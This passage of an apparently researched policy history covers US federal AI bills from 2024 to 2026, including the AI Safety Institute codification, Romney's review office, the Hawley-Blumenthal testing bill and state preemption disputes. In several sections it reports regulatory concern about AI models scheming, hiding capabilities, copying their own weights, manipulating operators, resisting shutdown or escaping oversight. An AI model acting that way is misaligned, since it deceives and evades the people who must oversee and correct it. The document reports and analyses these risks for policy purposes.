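Cruz objected from the opposite side. In his Senate Commerce Committee opening statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused large AI companies of regulatory capture. He said they exaggerated the dangers of their products, sent former employees into government to write the rules, and then applauded the result, which would protect them from smaller competitors and help China catch up. He wanted "incremental and targeted" laws, like his own Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes. According to MeriTalk, he said the Future of AI Innovation Act would write into law a "radical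 AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from big technology companies.

This description of the bill is hard to defend. The institute would have reported to the director of NIST, and the companies' formal role was in a consortium that also included academics and civil society. A small company could have ignored everything the institute published, so the bill alone probably would not have kept anyone out of the market.

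The worry about where voluntary standards might lead is more serious, because another law can make them compulsory. At the same markup, the committee approved the Thune-Klobuchar bill, which would have backed some federal testing standards with penalties. Anyone who opposed that bill had some reason to oppose a permanent office that could help write such standards. The House bill's ban on regulatory use would not have removed this risk entirely, since it covered the information companies shared with NIST, not the standards NIST published.

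### The failure at the end of the year

The Senate committee voted just before the August recess of an election year, which left little time to pass the AI bills. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) described them as unlikely to pass by themselves. They were more likely to pass if attached to a bill that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Schumer and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spent months discussing a package of AI measures to attach to such a bill.

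Republicans won the White House and the Senate in November and kept the House. The sponsors still hoped to act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the bill would move, perhaps in the annual defense bill. Lieu thought it had "a reasonable shot".

On December 7 the negotiators released the final text of the defense bill. Axios (2024) reported that it omitted the AI package. The text did establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence agency. Congress was thus willing to create an AI office by law that winter, but for intelligence and defense work.

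The AI bills had one more chance to pass, as part of a bill to keep the government open until March. The text released on December 17 included Cruz's Take It Down Act and several measures on competition with China, but not the AI bills that their sponsors had been pushing for, according to Axios (2024).

The best evidence about who stopped the Senate bill is a December 12 report by Axios (2024) that Cruz and a few other Republican senators, whom it did not name, had kept several AI measures out of the year-end legislation. Axios also reported that Cruz considered such bills an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. He was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, which would give him even more influence over any AI bill.

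Schumer blamed Senate Republicans more broadly. In a floor speech recorded on GovInfo, he said that they "chose to walk away" from the talks after the election, though he also said that his talks with Johnson were continuing. As the Democratic leader, he had an interest in blaming Republicans. Dowdall, in *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*, wrote more neutrally that important lawmakers decided to leave AI policy to the next Congress and administration.

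Explanations other than Cruz's stated reason are mostly inference. A week after the election, Axios (2024) suggested that Republicans had little incentive to make deals with Democrats when they could take control by waiting a few weeks. This is plausible and fits the timing of the collapse, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Cruz had been trying to replace the bill since July, when nobody knew who would win, and Obernolte, a Republican, was still looking for a way to pass his own bill in the lame-duck session. The election probably made it easier for existing opponents to refuse and gave other Republicans less reason to argue with them. Foster had a simpler explanation, that Republicans would not support anything that might cost money or look like regulation.

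Young, frustrated, told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill and was "happy to call it something else", which showed that he thought much of the problem was political. He also said that nobody had ever raised a substantive objection to it. That was not quite fair to Cruz, who had a real objection to government standards for AI, though he directed most of it at Biden's order and the regulation he expected to follow.

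On December 18 Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, four and a half months after her committee had approved it. The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action. The full House never voted on H.R. 9497 either, and both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. In June 2026 Obernolte introduced a successor, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), but the official description of its purpose no longer mentioned safety.

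## 2024: The proposed AI Safety Review Office

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-UT), Jerry Moran (R-KS), Jack Reed (D-RI), and Angus King (I-ME) outlined a system in which the government could refuse to let developers release an AI model. The bills to codify the AI Safety Institute, including the one Cantwell and Young introduced two days later, would not have given the government that power. In December, the four senators turned their outline into the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616), which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

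### The framework of April 2024

Romney came to AI through national security. He was the senior Republican on a Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and the two led a hearing on the dangers of AI and other new technologies, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, he said he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

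The four senators sent their framework to Schumer's working group, which was then finishing its roadmap. Their covering letter also warned about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, but the framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. This narrow scope probably made it easier for Republicans to support, since Cruz and others objected most strongly to federal guidance on bias.

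The framework, reprinted in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described these models as "still yet to be developed". GPT-4 was therefore exempt, although the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have covered it.

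Federal oversight would have begun before a model was trained. Companies that sold or rented out very large amounts of computing power would have had to check their customers and report large purchases. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. They would then have needed a license to release it. Licenses could have been tiered, so that a low-risk model might be released with open weights while a riskier one would be available only to vetted customers.

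The senators did not choose a regulator. They offered four options:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments in American companies for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls;
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information;
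- a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models did not fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

Schumer's roadmap, published a month later, and its associated material mentioned existential risks only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told the reporter that his plan was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

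### What the December bill covered

The senators, now joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced their bill on December 19, the day after Cantwell reported the codification bill to the full Senate. Since April, Donald Trump had won the presidency and the sponsors had adjusted their language. In April, Romney had spoken of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". The matching sentence in Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* mentioned only national security, and the bill's title referred to preserving American dominance.

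The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up the new office to oversee the models. An Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence Safety, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have led the office and would have needed experience in national security. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. The bill authorized $50 million, five times what Congress had given the AI Safety Institute that year.

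The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added radiological threats to the list. The Secretary of Commerce would have reviewed the definition at least every two years but could only have recommended changes, so the threshold would have stayed the same until Congress passed another law.

Two parts of the definitions look careless. The bill covered a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that excludes models that nobody outside the company can use yet, which the office was supposed to review. The sponsors presumably meant models intended for American users. The bill also counted anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose) as a developer. A small company that adapted a large open model might have had to meet the same standards as the laboratory that built it, although the bill's opening section called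 on the government not to shut out new entrants.

The bill would have placed some duties on other companies. Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report each center's owner and location. Cloud computing providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to identify their foreign customers, find out where they would use the product, and report any who might threaten national security. The bill did not preempt state laws.

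### A model's path through the review

Suppose the bill had become law, the office had issued its rules, and a company was training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

While choosing data and training the model, the company would have to follow the office's red-teaming standards, which could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would also have to protect the model's weights according to standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for network security, and report to the office on both. It would not have to announce the training run in advance, because the sponsors had dropped that requirement from the framework.

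Once the model was ready, the company would run a test written by the office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", and send in the results. The test had to measure how much the model increased the danger above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered model. The bill left the method open. To test for biological risk, for example, the office might have asked the company to compare how far two groups of non-experts got in planning an attack, one with the model and one without. Since the baseline excluded only covered models, it could include what people could do with smaller models. As those improved, a new model would appear to add less danger.

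The company would then notify the under secretary that it wanted to release the model. The bill said the under secretary "may initiate a review", so if the office chose not to review the model, the company would not have needed approval to release it.

If the under secretary started a review, the office would grade the company's results with a standard scoring guide, decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and check that the company had followed the other rules. It could demand any additional materials it considered necessary, which might have included access to the model, although the bill did not specify this. The review had to end within 90 days after the office accepted the company's notice, but the bill set no deadline for accepting it.

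The under secretary could prohibit release only after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A worry about fraud or bias would not have been enough. The office would have had to explain a refusal, and the company could then have improved its safeguards and requested another review, which the office could not decline. It could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. If the company took a month to add safeguards and every official used all the time available, the process would have gone like this:

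| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The office accepts the company's notice and begins a review |
| 90 | Deadline for completing the review |
| 95 | Deadline for telling the company that it may not release the model |
| 126 | The company requests a second review |
| 215 | Deadline for completing the second review |
| 220 | Deadline for telling the company of a second refusal |
| 310 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide an appeal filed on day 220 |

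Ten months is a long time in the AI industry, but a company that passed its first review would have waited about three months. A company refused the first time could have appealed instead of requesting a second review.

Anyone who knowingly released a model after a refusal could have gone to prison for up to ten years. A company that broke any other rule, such as by skipping the test, would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law.

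### Whether this was licensing

The April framework proposed licensing and used that word. The December bill did not use the word and did not require a license in the strict sense. A developer had to test its model and notify the office, but could then go ahead without approval unless the government objected. The sponsors compared this process to CFIUS.

They also said the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval", and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase. The bill does not state such a presumption, but it more or less follows from how the review worked. The under secretary did not have to review a model or prohibit a dangerous one, and could prohibit release only by notifying the company within five days of finishing the review. Without that notice, the company could proceed.

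A more serious gap concerned the 90-day review period. FedScoop reported that developers would have to give the office this time to review a model's safeguards, but the bill did not expressly require them to wait. It made it illegal to release a model that the under secretary "has prohibited", and no prohibition would exist until the under secretary made a decision. A company that had tested a model and submitted the results could have argued that it could release the model immediately. For an open model, a later refusal would have come too late. The under secretary had to issue regulations to implement the review and could perhaps have used them to require a wait. That would have made the system close to licensing in practice, at least for the models the office chose to review.

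The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. The under secretary could prohibit or allow a release but had no stated power to approve a model for vetted customers only. The office also could have done little about a danger discovered a year after release, because its power to prohibit depended on a review that had to end within months.

Even with these gaps, the office would have been very different from the AI Safety Institute. Romney's bill gave the institute a supporting role, in which NIST "may" use it to offer technical help and advice to developers and the new office. Developers could have ignored that advice, but a company that skipped the test would have faced daily fines, and the office could have blocked a model found to help people make nerve agents.

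The difference in openness was smaller. The under secretary would have sent Congress yearly figures on the number and outcomes of the office's reviews, but the bill did not require the office to publish its findings on particular models.

### Supporters and critics

Two advocacy groups welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) argued that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation" by combining the 90-day limit and the presumption of approval with severe penalties. The high threshold did help limit the burden by keeping the number of covered companies low. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's treatment of companies that fine-tune large models, and with a delay that could have lasted most of a year after a refusal.

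Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize the October letter in support of codification, also backed this much stronger bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI that the group had seen. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, described it as a safeguard against both the misuse of powerful models and their "misalignment", which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The bill did little about misalignment, because the office could not have required tests for anything outside the listed threats. A model that deceived its developers would have mattered to the office only if the deception contributed to one of those threats. The under secretary would have studied unforeseen risks every two years and reported to Congress, but could not have blocked a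 model based on the findings.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that considers advanced AI a possible threat to human existence, had raised this problem in May. In its comments on the framework, MIRI (2024) called the plan an excellent first step but noted that it dealt only with people misusing AI. MIRI wanted developers to also test whether a model might act dangerously on its own, for example by copying its weights to another computer or manipulating the people who operate it. It wanted these tests to begin during development, since a model could do such things during training or while only the company's staff were using it. The senators did not add these tests to their bill, which required red-teaming during training only for the listed threats and applied the review only when a company wanted to give outsiders access.

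MIRI also estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many. The new model would fall below the bill's computing threshold and would not be covered. MIRI therefore wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the Secretary could only have recommended a change to Congress.

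MIRI's remaining objection was that AI laboratories should not be "grading their own homework". It asked the senators to require outside audits of both safety and security, by the oversight body or another organization. The proposed tests were close to what MIRI had warned against. The government would have written them and judged the results, but companies would have run them, and a company that wanted to pass could have tried less hard to draw out its model's dangerous abilities. Investigators might have struggled to prove this because, as MIRI noted, nobody had a reliable way to measure whether a test had revealed everything a model could do. The office's power to demand more materials would have helped only if its staff suspected a problem.

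IBM, by contrast, opposed any government licensing or oversight of advanced models. In June, Chris Padilla, the company's vice president for government affairs, told reporters that the government should instead let the courts hold developers and users liable for harm. According to Roll Call, he also argued that a large community of programmers examining open models could spot dangers better than a single company checking its own product. This is a fair criticism of letting companies test their own models, and IBM and MIRI held similar views on that point. The argument is weaker for the threats the senators had chosen, because finding a danger in an open model does not undo its release.

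### How the bill ended

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no later action. The bill received no hearing or vote and lapsed with the codification bills fifteen days after its introduction.

The sponsors had little reason to expect the bill to pass in that Congress. Romney had called it a "starting point for discussion", and both advocacy groups were already talking about the next Congress. Romney would not be in that Congress, because he had decided not to run again in 2024. His term ended on the day the bill expired.

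His four cosponsors stayed in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as "now defunct". A new version would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee again. Moran was still a member in September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025), but the chairman was now Cruz, who had fought even the voluntary AI Safety Institute.

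## 2025: A bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in government testing, run by the Energy Department instead of CAISI. In 2023 the two senators had called for a licensing body right away, but this bill would have the government gather evidence first and then recommend what permanent oversight Congress should create.

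### Who would have to take part

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

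The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use, so a company that heavily adapted someone else's large model could count as one. Deploying a system means giving people outside the company access to it, including by releasing it as open source. The bill makes no exception for models already on the market, so a company still selling access to an older model above the threshold would apparently have to comply.

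Developers would have two duties. They would have to "participate in the program", and they would have to give the secretary, on request, the materials the program needs. The secretary could ask for:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system, which the bill does not explain further;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

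Under the words "on request," a developer would not have to send anything until the department asked. The department could ask for only a technical description, or for everything, including the model weights.

No one could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. The fine for violating either duty or the ban on deployment would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, so a year of violations would cost at least $365 million. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged this enough to stop large companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. But the bill does not name an official to impose the fine or provide a way to appeal it, which is too little procedure for a penalty of that size. The duties would also apply as soon as the bill became law, as PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*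 pointed out, up to three months before the program had to exist.

### What the program would test

The program would collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

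This goes well beyond the weapons and cyber risks in Romney's bill. It partly meets MIRI's complaint that the senators behind that bill had thought only about people misusing AI, because testing would now cover a model that resisted shutdown even if nobody was misusing it. The definition of loss of control is loose. It lists seven kinds of behavior, and only the last mentions harm. The first is that a system acts contrary to its instructions or programming, which would include many ordinary software faults.

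The department would run standardized and classified tests. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers', and its methods would have to match or exceed expected real-world jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks found, and the department would develop recommended ways to contain them. The bill does not require the department to publish these reports.

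### Whether a model would have to pass

Several press accounts suggested that developers would need government approval to release a model under the bill. Nextgov wrote that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the daily fine was for operating "without government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals".

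The bill does not require a model to pass a test before release. It sets no passing grade and gives the secretary no power to approve or refuse a release. A person may not deploy a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", but that subsection requires only that developers participate in the testing program and hand over materials. If government testers found that a model could help terrorists attack a power station, the company could still release it, as long as it had cooperated.

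The sponsors' announcement, which Senator Hawley's office published as *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), fits this reading. It described a duty to submit product information before deployment and did not call it an approval process. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary giving its author's own views, likewise called the requirement "disclosure before deployment".

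It is unclear how much a developer must do to "participate." The program must "offer" testing, which sounds optional, but the department could argue that a developer that declined the tests had not participated. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, read the bill as requiring developers to submit their systems for testing, which is probably what the sponsors intended. The question is harder when a developer has cooperated fully but its tests are unfinished. On a plain reading, the developer could go ahead. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on the number of requests, so a secretary who wanted to delay a model could keep making requests.

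That possibility partly supports an objection from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Reason quoted him as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill contains no veto, but a determined official might have been able to improvise a temporary one.

The bill therefore counts as compulsory access, one step below licensing. It would require more information than Romney's bill would, but make less use of it.

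| | Romney bill, 2024 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | New office in the Commerce Department | New program in the Energy Department |
| Power to refuse a release | Yes, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | None |
| Time limit for the government's work on a model | 90 days per review | None |
| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |
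| Prison | Up to ten years for release after a refusal | None |
| Money authorized | $50 million | None |

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI, based on the test results. If the department took the full 90 days allowed to set up the program, it would have nine months left to test models and write the plan. The secretary would then update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

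The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and a structure for enforcing them. It would outline automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether the work needed more money, a new office or a new agency. It would also have to assess whether the tested systems might escape human oversight or threaten human existence, and set out options for responding to any danger that looked imminent. The plan could therefore recommend a licensing body like the one in the 2023 framework. By then, a few years of compulsory testing might have narrowed the disagreement over what counts as a safe model.

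The plan would also cover how close the tested systems were to "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as a system that can work by itself for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed human performance in most fields, and potentially change itself in ways that could get around human control. A system would have to have all three characteristics or be easy to modify so that it had them. The second characteristic is less demanding than the word "superintelligence" suggests, since a system that only equaled people in most fields would meet it.

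A separate clause in the list of the program's activities directs the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization". Reason called this part of the bill ominous, while the MIRI commentary said it showed that the sponsors were serious about the danger. The clause only requires the department to propose options. Congress would have to pass another law to carry them out, including any takeover of a company.

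MIRI's commentary said the plan should also explain how the United States could be sure that nobody was building superintelligence abroad. It also criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. That criticism is mostly right, though the bill is unclear about disclosure before training. Its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the secretary could perhaps request information at that stage. But a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a company could reply that no such system existed yet.

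### Energy or Commerce

Congress had considered the Energy Department for AI work before. The 2024 codification bill would have used the department's laboratories for testbeds, and Romney's April framework listed the department as a possible regulator. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, from the office of Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, proposed a program in 2024 to promote AI in the department's own work. The bill's text in ETO AGORA expressly included the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

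The department's main advantage is that it already has most of what classified testing requires. Biometric Update pointed to its expertise in national security research and its supercomputers, which are among the world's most capable. Testers can't tell whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon unless they know the right answer, and few people outside the weapons laboratories are allowed to know it.

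The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gave CAISI no role, although CAISI had more experience with the companies than the Energy Department did because of its voluntary testing agreements. FAI's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), written about a later draft that reused the bill's text, called CAISI "a far more natural home for model evaluations". FAI noted that CAISI already had relationships with the national laboratories and developers, and saw no reason to build a second testing program from scratch in 90 days with no additional money.

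FAI favored Commerce partly because it opposed compulsory testing. It valued CAISI because developers cooperated with it voluntarily, and it feared the center would become an "FDA for AI models", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Someone who wants mandatory tests could still prefer Commerce, as Romney's group did. Energy looks better suited to testing for weapons risks, while CAISI looks better suited to testing for almost everything else and could start sooner. Neither has obvious expertise in the labor market. The sponsors could have made the two work together but did not.

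### Objections and replies

FAI's most concrete objection was about security. A file of model weights that fits on a thumb drive can represent billions of dollars of research, and every copy gives foreign spies another target. FAI counted 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's systems between 2010 and 2014. It also cited the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which Russian intelligence got into the business networks of the department and the NNSA, and a July 2025 breach at the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

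This record is a good reason not to keep weights on the department's ordinary networks. It is weaker evidence about classified systems, which agencies keep separate. The department's staff could perhaps test a model on the company's own computers, because the bill does not require the department to hold a copy of the weights. But the bill does not require staff to test models there where possible, and it sets no security standards for whatever the department receives.

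Reason objected that compliance would take time and money that companies could otherwise spend on keeping America ahead. The MIRI commentary listed the same burden as a strength, calling it a precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary, "even small ones". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress had to get serious about oversight. The burden would depend largely on how much the department asked for and how fast it worked, neither of which the bill controls.

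The range of risks covered by the bill also drew criticism. Hawley promoted the bill as a defense of American jobs, but *Reason* called the danger of AI soon replacing workers "overblown". Even if Hawley is right, a laboratory test of one model cannot show much about its effect on employment, which depends on how employers use it. The department could not block a model over its effect on jobs, which limits the harm of including them in the bill, but their inclusion could justify much wider requests for information.

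Daniel Ho of Stanford University thought that testing before release was important but "not enough". He also wanted developers to report harmful incidents after release, so that the government could learn as the technology changed. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" at length but does not require anyone to report one.

Other critics worried that the bill would lead to further regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) acknowledged that the bill gave the department no formal regulatory power, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. That outcome is not certain, since further regulation would need another vote in Congress. But the bill requires the department to recommend licensing rules, so the sponsors plainly expected the program to lead to more regulation.

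### The bill's standing and Blackburn's draft

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, although the program would be in the Energy Department. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists that referral as the latest action. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

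Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, became a cosponsor of the bill on March 19, 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition might still stop it.

The day before, Blackburn had released a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described as an attempt to deliver the national AI law that Trump wanted. Title VI of the draft repeats the operative text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill almost word for word, including the threshold, the minimum fine, the nationalization clause and the seven-year limit. One change is that most of the act would take effect 180 days after enactment, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA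 AI Act Section-by-Section*, so developers' duties would apparently begin after the deadline for setting up the program.

Title VI of Blackburn's draft would give the compulsory program to Energy, while Title IX would codify CAISI at Commerce's NIST, with voluntary standards and testbeds. FAI called this duplication, but some supporters wanted both. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, praised both the Energy program and the permanent authorization of CAISI.

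Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its own framework for AI legislation, which asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). An evaluation program inside an existing department might have narrowly satisfied that request, but a ban on releasing models without taking part in the program would have been harder to reconcile with the "minimally burdensome" national standard the administration wanted.

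## 2025 to March 2026: The dispute over state AI laws

Before the White House published its framework, supporters of a national standard had twice failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. Neither attempt would have created a federal AI office, but the dispute affected later bills that would. The administration, several of the largest AI companies and many Republicans would accept new federal duties for developers only if they replaced state rules. Most Democrats and some Republicans, including Hawley, would not give up state rules in exchange for an office like CAISI, which cannot require companies to do anything.

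### What California and New York require

The two state laws that matter most for frontier models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

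These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

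New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and signed it that December. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026) noted that the act also creates an Office of AI Transparency in the state's financial regulator.

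Both laws make reporting mandatory, but neither requires a license or a government test. A developer that reports honestly may release a model that worries state officials. These duties are still stronger than anything in the 2024 bills to codify the federal AI Safety Institute. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but no such federal rule existed.

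### The moratorium of 2025

Neither law was in force when Republicans first tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025, Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium at a hearing. Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency two years earlier, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) described the original proposal as a ten-year ban on states doing anything to regulate AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill.

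Republicans were moving that bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal money, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now*. States would have had to pause their AI rules to stay eligible for additional funds from a broadband program. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

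The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) put the new funding at $500 million. Democrats argued that the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the program's existing $42.45 billion, which would have made the pause hard for any state to refuse.

Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and legislators from all 50 states. Cantwell and Blackburn held a joint event with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee on June 18, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

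Blackburn nevertheless came close to saving the moratorium. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. But critics said states still could not have enforced an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On the evening of June 30 Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted.

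The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision, and the only senator to vote no, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the wider budget bill. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from voting to keep the provision. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought that only hours before the vote it might still have survived.

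### The defense bill and the executive order

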